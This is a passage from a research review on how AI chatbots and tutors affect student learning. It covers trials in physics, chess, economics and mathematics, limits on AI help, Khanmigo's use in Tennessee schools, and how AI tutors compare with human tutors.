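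| Did both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Had it do the work | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The seven students who left the work to ChatGPT handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Contractor and Reyes did not randomise this comparison, and seven students are far too few to establish a loss. It is also uncertain which students belong in this group, because an AI model that read the same conversations put 18 in it. The seven knew more about their topics at the start than the students who asked for explanations, so they weren't simply the weakest, but they may have cared less about learning.

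Contractor and Reyes found six other experiments that provide better evidence for the distinction. These experiments steered randomly chosen learners towards working with an AI instead of having it do the work. In four of them, those learners scored higher on later tests.

### When tutoring outweighs delegation

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model of how students choose to work. A student divides effort between research, meaning reading and searching, and writing. Both produce knowledge:

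knowledge = (a + t) × research + b × writing.

Here a is how much the student learns from each unit of research, b is how much they learn from each unit of writing, and t is how much AI tutoring adds to the learning from each unit of research. The student cares about knowledge and about the quality of the essay, which depends on the writing and the knowledge behind it. Each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

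A student who delegates the essay to the AI no longer improves it by working, so they do less writing and also less research. This table sets t at 0.5 and every other constant in the model at 1. The units have no real-world meaning:

| | Research | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 3 | 3 | 1.5 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 3.25 |

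Tutoring adds 2.5 to the knowledge of a student who still writes the essay. Delegating the essay lowers that student's knowledge by 3 because the essay no longer gives them a reason to work, and by another 1.25 because they use the tutoring less. The net effect is 2.5 − 3 − 1.25 = −1.75, so the student ends up knowing less than with no AI. If fewer than 59% of a class delegated, the class average would still rise, even though the students who delegated would know less.

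The model also suggests that comparing types of user may be misleading, because students who value knowledge less are more likely to delegate and would also have worked less without AI. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of delegating with a difference in motivation. Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain results they already had, so its agreement with those results is weak evidence for it.

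### A physics tutor and an average across trials

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested a purpose-built AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), half the students took a lesson at home with the tutor while the other half took a parallel lesson in class, with group activities led by an instructor. The groups swapped the following week. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and they improved on their pretest scores by about twice as much after the AI lesson.

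Riva and colleagues note that the AI lesson also took less time. But the students felt more engaged in it, so they may have worked harder for a shorter time. The lessons also differed in location and pace, since students at home could work at their own speed. Students took the test right after the lesson, so it measures learning but not retention.

Gains like these are fairly common in trials with students. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other randomised trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took an unaided test. Students who learned with AI scored 0.19 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The review left out working professionals and general online participants, so the average doesn't reflect the losses found by Shen and Tamkin or by Liu and colleagues. It also combines ordinary chatbots with tutors designed to withhold answers, so a school can't use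 it to predict the effect of either.

### Why did they learn more?

The AI may have helped by supplying worked examples, as cognitive load theory would suggest. This explanation fits the cover letter results well, since people who only saw an example gained as much as those who practised with the tool. But no group saw an equally good letter written by a person, so the experiments don't show that the example had to come from an AI.

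Seeing good examples can't explain every result. The programmers who learned Trio with AI could get complete, correct code, but they learned less than those without it. Lira and colleagues suggest that people can quickly see the principles behind a good letter by reading it, whereas the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem often doesn't show how to reach it. Examples were probably less important for Contractor and Reyes's students, who mostly used ChatGPT for explanations, and for the physics students, whose tutor also guided them through a lesson.

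If examples were the reason for the benefit, beginners should have gained most. Lira and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on people's pretest score or education. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because nearly everyone scored low on the pretest (3.3 out of 10 on average) and few could have been experts in these five principles. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers that fits the prediction even less well. While the lawyers had AI, it improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts, but on a later task without AI, it was mainly the senior lawyers who did better.

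Alternatively, the AI may have removed effort that the test did not require. This fits Contractor and Reyes's test scores. Students with AI access spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time writing and 4.4 points more reading and searching. The test asked about the topic, which was new to them, whereas they had been writing essays for years.

The cover letter result counts against the first prediction. The AI rewrote a letter during practice, and the test then asked people to rewrite one. The prediction implies that they should have done worse than people who had practised rewriting on their own, but they did not. One could reply that the test mainly required people to recognise a good letter, which the AI had left to them, but nobody specified this before the experiment.

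The third explanation is that the comparison group's practice was ineffective. This clearly applies to the cover letters, where practising alone was hardly better than skipping practice, even though people received one AI-written suggestion afterwards. A programmer whose code fails knows that something is wrong, but someone who rewrites a letter can't easily tell whether it has improved. Retrieval practice has the same problem when learners recall little and get no feedback. The 0.38 SD advantage is therefore over practice that taught people almost nothing, and the advantage of AI was smaller when the alternative was an editor.

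In the other two trials, AI did better than a method that was already working, so poor practice in the comparison group does not explain the results. Contractor and Reyes's students without AI improved by about 1 SD in the session, and the Harvard instructors had refined their physics class over many years.

### Does effort itself cause learning?

Lira and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, people who make less effort learn less. They argue that AI can reduce effort and still improve learning if it raises the learning rate, which they calculate as improvement divided by effort. People who practised with AI improved by 0.61 points per minute, and those who practised alone by 0.32. But this rate is calculated from the improvement it is supposed to explain, so it will be higher for any method that teaches more in the same time, whatever the reason.

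Researchers can measure effort before the test, independently of its result. Lira and colleagues measured it in several ways, with inconsistent results. People who practised with AI rated their effort at 5.9 out of 10, against 6.5 for those who practised alone. In the main analysis, the AI group made about a quarter as many keystrokes, but the raw averages, which a few heavy typists influence more, were 383 with AI and 431 without, a difference of 11%. The AI group also practised for 0.44 minutes less in the main analysis, but another analysis in the same paper found no significant difference in time. None of these measures captures how hard someone thinks. For example, a person can study an example closely without pressing any keys.

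Comparisons between randomly assigned groups give clearer evidence, and they show that extra editing taught people next to nothing in this task. In the second experiment, people who practised with the AI worked 2.3 minutes longer than those who only looked at an example, but learned no more. In the first, people who practised alone did several minutes of work that the no-practice group skipped, and it made almost no difference to how much they learned.

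Other kinds of effort do help, as when Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled a passage instead of spending the same time rereading it. Learning therefore depends more on the kind of effort than on the amount. This agrees with Bjork's view that many difficulties are undesirable. The cover letter results contradict only the simpler belief that all hard work helps people learn.

A supporter of that belief could answer that only useful effort counts. Researchers would then have to say in advance which effort is useful, as they must with "desirable" difficulties, and measure how much of it people make during practice. Useful effort might include noticing where a letter breaks one of the five principles.

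### What learners and forecasters believed

These experiments gave little support to the prediction that AI users overestimate their learning by more than other people do. After practice, people who had rewritten letters with AI rated their learning at 6.0 out of 10 and those who had practised alone rated theirs at 5.9, although the AI group had learned more. The AI group also felt that they had worked less hard, which should have raised their ratings if ease makes learners overestimate their learning.

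Contractor and Reyes found something similar. Students with and without AI judged their knowledge about equally after the first session. After the second test a week later, both groups guessed that they had answered about 37–38% of the questions correctly, when the true average was 51%. The AI group had scored slightly higher, so it underestimated its score by more. This only partly tests the prediction, because the students were judging a test they had just taken instead of forecasting one. The Turkish pupils who used AI did overestimate how much they had learned, so overestimation may be more likely when the AI has harmed learning.

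People who had not used the AI for the task made larger mistakes about how much it helped learning, with some underestimating its effect and others overestimating it. Lira and colleagues described their first experiment to 150 people, and 65% expected practice alone to teach more than practice with AI. Another 150 expected to learn more from the editors than from the AI tool, and would have paid 38 cents for an editor's feedback but 28 cents for the tool's. At Middlebury, by contrast, the students without AI thought it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect of 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.0. Access was assigned at random, so a single session with AI seems to have made students' estimates of its benefit much more accurate.

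## Does it help to delay or limit AI help?

Steering learners towards working with an AI, instead of leaving the work to it, has often raised their scores on later tests. Schools and software companies can try to do this by limiting the help. Limits can change when help arrives, who decides to use it, or how much of a solution it reveals. For example, a tutor for quadratic equations could stay locked for ten minutes, open only when a program judges that the student is stuck, or stay open but never show a full solution. Several trials changed two of these at once, so working out which one mattered takes some care.

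### Ten minutes of reading first

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a fixed delay in AI access on 334 students in a Berlin laboratory. The students had 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook for a multiple-choice test. One group had only the text, a second could also ask a GPT-4 tutor about it from the start, and a third could use the same tutor only after reading for ten minutes. Students could not take notes and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

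Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that the delay would help, because students need some grasp of a text before they can ask good questions about it, and those with free access might turn to the tutor too soon. But students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text, while the delayed group scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Free access beat delayed access by 0.21 SD (p = 0.066). If the delay made no difference, about 7% of such trials would show a gap at least this large, so the result is weak evidence that the delay did harm and no evidence that it helped.

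The chat records may explain this result. Students with free access still used the book, reading for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question and then gradually asking more. Students in the delayed group asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available, then fewer over time. Fischer and colleagues think the delayed group had accumulated difficulties while reading, whereas students with free access could resolve each one as it arose.

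Students without AI thought it best to read for about 17 minutes before using a tutor. The delayed group enjoyed preparing for the test more than the text-only group did. It was about as confident of its score as the group with free access, although it had gained less.

This was not a fair test of productive failure, because all three groups started with instruction from the textbook and had no problems to solve until the test. The delay therefore held back a second explanation rather than an answer. Without exercises, students also had little work for the tutor to take over, so early help should do little harm. The test came straight after the studying, so it did not measure retention.

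### Trying a problem before seeing the answer

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) came closer to an attempt-first arrangement. The researchers gave 1,200 people practice math problems. Some people tried each problem before seeing the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. The researchers separately varied whether people also got an explanation written by a language model. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, people learned most when they tried the problems before consulting the model's explanations. Seeing the answer first probably made the attempt less useful, because someone who already knows the answer has little reason to search for a method.

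In *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, Akgun and Toker (2025) gave students in a Pennsylvania university statistics course a problem they were not expected to be able to solve. The students had just learned a simple version of the chi-square test, which checks whether counts differ from what one would expect. They then had to find out whether employees' password strength varied between a company's departments, which requires a more advanced version. A randomly chosen group first answered questions about the problem on their own, such as how to calculate the expected counts, while the other group could use ChatGPT immediately. Both groups then worked through the analysis with ChatGPT, using the same prepared prompts, and took a test about a different scenario.

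The students who had tried first averaged 91.9% and the others 78.6%, a difference of 1.54 SD. That is more than four times the average benefit of productive failure, and there are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. The results cover only 60 students. Akgun and Toker excluded anyone who left the initial questions unanswered, which could have removed careless students only from the group that tried first. That group also went over the main ideas once more than the others did.

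A second experiment the following semester also suggests that the benefit of trying first may be smaller. One group answered the same initial questions, used ChatGPT and took the same final test, but averaged only 85.7%. Based on that group's score, the benefit is closer to seven points than 13, though this is a loose comparison between different students in different semesters. Another group answered questions from an AI coach that adapted to their replies. They averaged 83.6%, which was not significantly different from the group with fixed questions. The experiments on productive failure also found no measurable benefit from guidance during the attempt.

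The experiment also only partly followed the productive failure method, because everyone followed the same prompts afterwards, regardless of what they had written in their attempts. A lasting benefit is unproven, since the students took the test in the same session.

Akgun and Toker also describe older experiments by Giebl and colleagues that used Google instead of a chatbot. People who tried to answer a question before searching later remembered more than people who searched straight away. The benefit was larger for those who already knew something about the topic, probably because people need some knowledge to make a useful attempt.

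### A program that decides when to open the AI

A fixed delay is the same whether or not a student is stuck. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) instead had a program control when students could use a chatbot. The 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. They had to get each question right to reach the next. One group could use the chatbot throughout, one never could, and for the third, the program could open it at any point during a text or leave it closed.

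The researchers trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. They rewarded it when learners finished a task and when it opened the chatbot after learners had struggled, and penalised it for opening the chatbot too early or letting a task drag on. They based these rewards on productive failure and cognitive load theory, so the program's timing reflected a guess about when help works best rather than evidence from test scores.

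After a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, the students answered similar questions without AI. Those who had had constant access to the chatbot averaged 4.03 out of 8, those whose access the program controlled averaged 5.11, and those who had had no access averaged 5.25. Controlled access beat constant access by 0.59 SD, but it was no better than having no AI.

The students whose chatbot access the program controlled may have done better because they used less AI, rather than because the program timed the help well. They sent an average of 2.5 requests, compared with 11.3 in the group with constant access, and 43% of them never used the chatbot. To separate the two explanations, the study would need another group that got the same amount of help at random times.

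The comparison between groups is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers assigned conditions by session and there were only nine sessions. One session of unusually tired or able students could have shifted a group's average. The experimenter also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they could, so students with constant access may have relied on it more than they would have by choice.

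A program that unlocks AI help after mistakes gives learners a reason to make them. One student admitted being tempted to answer wrongly on purpose to get access to the chatbot. Designers could instead require a written attempt, but students could fake that too.

The chatbot does not seem to have made students more overconfident. Those who always had it overestimated their test scores by 1.28 questions, and those who never had it by 1.34. This is more evidence against the prediction that AI users overestimate their learning more than others do, although these students, too, were judging a test they had just taken.

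Constant access helped in Berlin but seems to have hurt in Rotter and colleagues' experiment, probably because the tasks differed. In Rotter and colleagues' experiment, students could paste a question into the chatbot and go on to the next text with its answer. The Berlin students had no questions to paste, so they used the tutor mainly to understand or summarise the text. Limiting when students can use AI is more likely to help when the AI could otherwise do the exercise.

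### A button that shows the best move

In the longest trial of who should control the help, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had more than 200 chess-club students train for 12 weeks in an app, playing against a chess engine set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted every player at important positions that there was an optimal move to find, but didn't show it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the move or revealed the better one and explained it. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

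Both groups therefore had AI and saw solutions, but only players with the button could choose to see a solution without first making an attempt.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while players without the button improved by 64%. Players with the button did better during training games but worse when tested without help. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also played 24% fewer games, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding.

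Playing less can explain part of the difference. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have reduced the gain from 64% to

0.76 × 64% ≈ 49%.

The rest of the drop, from 49% to 30%, would then come from learning less in each game. The split is rough, since players may learn more from early games than from later ones, but it suggests that the button reduced both the amount of practice and how much players learned from it.

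According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers tested the players again some weeks after the training ended, and the gap was still there. Few trials of AI help have tested people after such a delay, so this is some of the better evidence that a limit can protect retention. The players with the button were already behind at the end of training, so the later gap isn't evidence that they forgot faster. Every player got the alerts, so we can't tell whether the alerts were better than training with no AI.

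The harm came mainly from pressing the button in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Pressing it when the move was obvious or far too hard to find made little difference. This fits Bjork's view that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. But players chose when to press, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups. The researchers call this range of difficulty the "zone of proximal development", psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term. Glessmer (2026) would have preferred another name, because Vygotsky was writing about what people can do with guidance from others.

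Players knew that the button was bad for their chess but pressed it anyway. Strong players and beginners both relied on it too much. The button reduced learning less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than similar players without it.

Self-control is an obvious explanation. In *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026), Fudenberg and Levine build an economic model in which a tempting extra option can make people worse off, even people who never use it, if resisting it takes effort. But AI can also lead people to acquire more skill in this model, so it can explain the chess result but doesn't predict it.

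Learners may also ask for help at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* examined the records of 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after doing well than after failing, yet their later play improved after feedback on failures and got worse after feedback on successes. The app in the 12-week trial avoided this problem by selecting the positions at which it gave feedback.

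Hamsa Bastani suggests that software could make students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limit how many they can request. Either might work, but the chess trial tested neither, and the designers of older tutoring programs had little evidence for the waits they built in.

### Physics homework for stronger and weaker students

*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a high school in south-west China. Each lasted five weeks and ended with the school's ordinary physics exam. The results differed between stronger and weaker students.

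In the first study, three groups of students reported their homework mistakes, and two of the groups got the problems they had missed again on the second and seventh days. One of these two groups also got AI-written hints and, in a separate booklet, the workbook's answers. Its students were supposed to try each problem, read the hint, try again, and only then look up the answer. The other got the answers but no hints. The third group only reported its mistakes.

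Among the weakest third of students, those who got AI hints after an attempt scored 0.67 SD higher than those who got no feedback. Those who got only the workbook answers gained 0.74 SD, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Retrying old mistakes after a gap, which combines spacing with retrieval practice, could explain both gains without any contribution from the AI.

The hints made a clearer difference in the middle third. Students there who got only workbook answers scored 0.54 SD lower than those who got nothing back, while students who got hints did about as well as that group. The strongest third didn't gain significantly from either, and afterwards rated themselves lower on managing their own learning. Each of these comparisons involves only 10 to 17 students per group, and Dai and colleagues found no significant effect on exam scores across all 121 students.

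The second experiment, with 266 students, varied who chose the help. One group picked the problem and the type of help, such as a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice. In another group, students picked the problem and a program picked the help. Overall, neither group differed significantly from students without the system. In the strongest third of students, those who chose their own help scored 0.38 SD higher than those without the system. When the program chose, the gain was 0.31 SD and not significant, but the two gains are too close to show that students chose better than the program.

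That single positive result is also fragile. Dai and colleagues compared two kinds of help in three ability groups, making six tests. If neither kind of help had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Fewer than half of the students in either group used the system at all.

The physics results don't really contradict the chess trial, in which skill gave no protection. Physics students submitted requests on paper in the evening and got replies the next day that left out the final answer, while chess players got the best move at once. Letting strong students ask for help is probably safer when the help is slow and incomplete, though no trial has directly compared instant and next-day help.

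### Making pupils stay with a problem

Withholding the answer doesn't ensure that pupils use the help they get. In the Turkish trial, pupils whose AI tutor gave hints did no better on the exam than pupils without AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that those pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't tell them the answers. The researchers' own experiment gave pupils a reason to care about the explanation.

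More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee spent one mathematics lesson on a practice program with videos and exercises. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to an AI tutor, which offered a hint for the first step and led pupils through a solution after a mistake. The others saw a worked solution instead. Separately, the researchers put half of all the pupils under a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. Under this rule, a pupil who got past one question without understanding it would soon be stuck on the next.

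A week later, pupils took a four-question test, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that other pupils had practised instead. Without the AI, the mastery rule had made pupils attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it had no detectable effect on test scores. A streak of correct answers is another measure of performance that can rise without learning, even when it comes from extra work rather than a chatbot.

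The AI tutor had little effect on pupils who could move on freely. Among pupils under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI answered the test question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The 3.1-point difference was marginally significant (p = 0.065), and scores were almost the same on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised. The gain is about 0.06 SD (0.031 / 0.48), since the SD for a question that 37% of pupils get right is √(0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 0.48. A single question is a crude measure, which makes any effect look smaller in SD. Practice alone, without AI or the mastery rule, had raised scores on the exercise by only 4.3 points.

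The result is more believable because of how pupils did after mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer. They took nearly three minutes longer to get there, so they reached fewer of the later exercises. For this reason, Oreopoulos and colleagues treat the first exercise as the cleanest comparison, but a school also has to consider the material that slower pupils never reached.

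Another way to keep learners working is to choose the problems well. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot, which held back answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, a program used their code edits and chatbot conversations to estimate how much each student knew, how fast they learned and how far they could get. It then simulated possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the most predicted progress and gave the student the first problem in it. After the student attempted that problem, the program repeated the process.

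Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose problems the program had chosen scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without devices. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reports that both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with adapted difficulty spent about three minutes longer on each. They spent roughly an hour on each module, while the others spent half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain. Students chose how long to work, so this estimate is less certain than the gain itself.

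Beginners gained 0.215 SD, and students with some Python experience gained 0.008 SD. Based on the reported p-values, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.06 to 0.48 SD, so the true effect may not have been larger for beginners. Everyone in the course had volunteered, for a certificate that could help with university applications. Less willing students might not have responded to harder problems by working longer.

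### Which limits help, and for whom?

A limit can look good because free access was harmful. The comparison with no AI is often much less flattering:

| Practice | Limit | Compared with free access to AI | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | Hints instead of answers | Better | About the same |
| Texts on social media | Program decides when AI opens | 0.59 SD better | About the same |
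| Economics textbook | Ten minutes' reading first | 0.21 SD worse | 0.13 SD better, not significant |
| Chess | No button for the best move | 64% improvement against 30% | Not tested |
| Mathematics, Tennessee | Guided help with a mastery rule | Not tested | 3.1 points better, marginal |

Where AI could do the exercise for students, limiting its help mostly prevented a loss. Limits have seldom produced a clear gain over practising without AI, and a school that wants such a gain will probably also need good explanations and well-chosen problems.

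Withholding solutions until the learner has tried has the best support of these limits. It worked for Kumar and colleagues' mathematics problems and for the chi-square test, and in chess the advantage lasted for weeks. This evidence doesn't support a timed delay, because a student can wait ten minutes without attempting anything. Nobody has yet used an AI and a delayed test to check the rest of the attempt-first prediction, which concerns concepts, transfer and teaching that builds on the attempt.

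The evidence on prior knowledge doesn't support separate rules for beginners and advanced learners. The gains for Python beginners and for strong physics students both come from uncertain subgroup results, and they involve different kinds of help. In Berlin, the tutor seemed to help students with low first-test scores most, but that difference could also be due to chance. None of these trials tested cognitive load theory's prediction, which would require comparing full explanations with attempts for both beginners and advanced learners on the same complex material. For now, being good at a subject is a poor reason to give someone unlimited access to solutions, given how the stronger chess players used theirs.

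Motivation and self-control may be a better guide. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, students who cared little about being bored gained 0.50 SD from a tutor, while those who cared more gained almost nothing. The keenest chess players lost the least from the button. But both traits were self-reported, so pupils would quickly learn what to answer if a school used such a questionnaire to decide who gets unrestricted AI.

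## Where does the comparison with a human tutor fail?

People often describe guided AI as a personal tutor, because both have to decide when to help and how much to reveal. But a human tutor can notice that a student is stuck, speak first and expect a reply. Many students barely use an AI tutor that waits for them to ask.

### What human tutors do

Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring raised scores by 2 standard deviations (SD) over ordinary classes. In a 2011 review of experiments that compared students who had a tutor with students who had none, Kurt VanLehn found a smaller average effect for human tutors, 0.79 SD. Programs that responded to each step of a student's work did about as well (0.76 SD), while programs that responded only to the final answer did much worse (0.31 SD).

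VanLehn also asked why human tutors are effective. Tutors rarely worked out the misconception behind an error, so expert diagnosis is an unlikely explanation. He thought they were probably effective because they give feedback and prompts often enough for students to catch their own mistakes and finish the reasoning themselves.

Merrill and colleagues described this balance in 1992. The tutors they observed watched for errors, let students do as much of the work as possible and stepped in before the students became too confused or frustrated. In a 2003 study of physics tutoring, VanLehn and colleagues found that students seldom learned from a tutor's explanation unless they had first got stuck. That resembles productive failure, but the researchers compared moments in ordinary sessions and did not randomly assign students to get stuck.

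Tutoring programmes in schools have smaller effects than VanLehn's average. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average in randomised trials at about 0.3 SD. School programmes face absences and staff shortages, and their tests usually cover more than the tutor taught. An effect of 0.3 SD is still three times that of the median education programme, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year.

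If software can respond to each step as well as a person can, a human tutor's remaining advantage may be keeping students working through the steps. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, lists the features that make tutoring work in schools, including frequent sessions, good teaching and a relationship that keeps students attending and taking part.

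### Two years with Khanmigo

Khanmigo is the AI tutor on Khan Academy, a website with videos and exercises. It responds with hints and questions and is set up to withhold answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades who were behind in mathematics spent their daily 25- to 40-minute remedial sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without a chatbot.

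The pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, and those still attending the sessions in the second year averaged 45 minutes. But pupils often practised without using the tutor. Of the 563 pupils whose messages the researchers could match to their exercises, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days. When pupils made a mistake in an exercise, which is when a tutor should be most useful, the median pupil sent a message 17% of the time.

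The researchers also sorted the messages:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Off-topic | 9.3% |

The short answers could show minimal effort, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will also get many short answers from cooperative pupils.

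Pupils in the chosen grades gained 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term on the district's mathematics test than pupils in the other grades. Over a school year the gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.08 SD in the second. These averages include pupils who had left the remedial sessions, often because they had improved. The second-year group was in the programme for about 60% of its time in the study, so the implied gain for a pupil who took part all year is about 0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, treats 0.14 as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

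That figure is for the practice and the tutor together, and practice alone could account for it. Pupils in the chosen grades practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. Eames and colleagues had estimated the gain from Khan Academy without AI at 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. Those rates predict a gain between

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD and 10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD,

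and the trial found 0.084. Pupils who mastered more skills also improved more, while those who chatted more did not, once Oreopoulos and Low had allowed for the skills mastered. None of this proves that Khanmigo taught nothing, because no group used Khan Academy without it.

A human tutor sitting beside these pupils would have seen their mistakes and said something about them. Khanmigo relied on pupils to ask for help, which struggling students are the least likely to do. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo after a mistake. Pupils may need more active help than that. In the one-lesson trial in the same district, the AI tutor led pupils through a solution as soon as they got something wrong, and its help made them more likely to get the next question right.

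When a student asks for help, a chatbot can give a full answer within seconds, whereas a human tutor may first ask what the student has tried. Designers can instruct a model to do the same, but humans and models also differ measurably in when they step in.

### Going elsewhere for the answer

Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, reports that many pupils tried to talk the AI tutor Khanmigo into giving them the answer. One argued that there was no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong. Students try this with human tutors too, but they can't easily get the answer from someone else during a session. A student using a guided AI tutor at home can open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab.

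Students spent less time on ALEKS word problems, which suggests that many of them did something like this, since ALEKS is itself a program for guided practice. So a trial in a supervised classroom, like the one in Turkey, may show how well guided help works only when students have no easy alternative. A human tutor doesn't permanently solve the problem either, since the student can still use a chatbot for homework after the tutor leaves.

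### What the AI knows about the learner

A human tutor sitting with a student sees the student's crossings-out and hesitations. A text chatbot may receive only the question the student types, which might not include the student's attempt. Khanmigo had access to the problem on the screen, but Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether pupils would make more use of an AI tutor that could also see them, speak to them or remember them.

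Gregory Kestin, whose AI tutor did better than a Harvard physics class, did not think such tutors were good at anything that requires knowing a lot about a person. The examples he gave KQED were what a student had already learned in class and which metaphor might work for them. His tutor used older models, and some chatbots now store information about users between conversations. Human tutors also know less about their students than this contrast implies, since VanLehn found that they rarely identified misconceptions. A tutor's memory of a student may matter more for their relationship than for diagnosing what the student misunderstands.

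An AI tutor can also be wrong. Several of the tutors in these trials used GPT-4, which solved over 90% of the problems in one collection of school mathematics and about 80% in a harder one (Gupta, 2025). A student practising hard problems with it would have seen errors regularly, and a beginner might not have recognised them. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so this difference from a human tutor is shrinking.

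An AI tutor can also misjudge what a learner needs, which better mathematics doesn't solve. In SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, a mother describes her daughter stumbling over the word "usually" while reading aloud to an AI tutor. The program had her spend time on the definition, but she knew what the word meant and had only failed to read it. This is one family's experience, and a human tutor might make the same mistake, but probably not if the child's face made it obvious that she knew the word.

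### Nobody is waiting

Skipping a session with a chatbot doesn't keep anyone waiting, unlike skipping one with a human tutor. Stanford researchers studied an AI reading tutor in two school districts where pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that pupils never came close enough to the intended amount to show whether the tutor worked.

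Assigning people to encourage the pupils increased their use of the AI tutor but did not improve their reading, so adding human encouragement does not make an AI tutor equivalent to a human one.

Teachers may be able to lend a program some of their authority. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that an Arizona district gave to 6,000 middle-school pupils. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, which is unusually high for educational software. Those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who did less, but nobody had assigned them to do more, and they may have been keener. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week.

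### A study assistant at Maryland

The University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant in autumn 2025, before offering it to all its students. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, and the researchers randomly assigned half of the instructors to add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, used materials the instructor selected, and gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode.

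In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course with and without access to an AI tutor. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections with access. Participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and handing in assignments, was 0.90 SD lower, and students were active on the course website on fewer days (a difference of 0.51 SD). The grade difference was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents had not been to university, as for other students.

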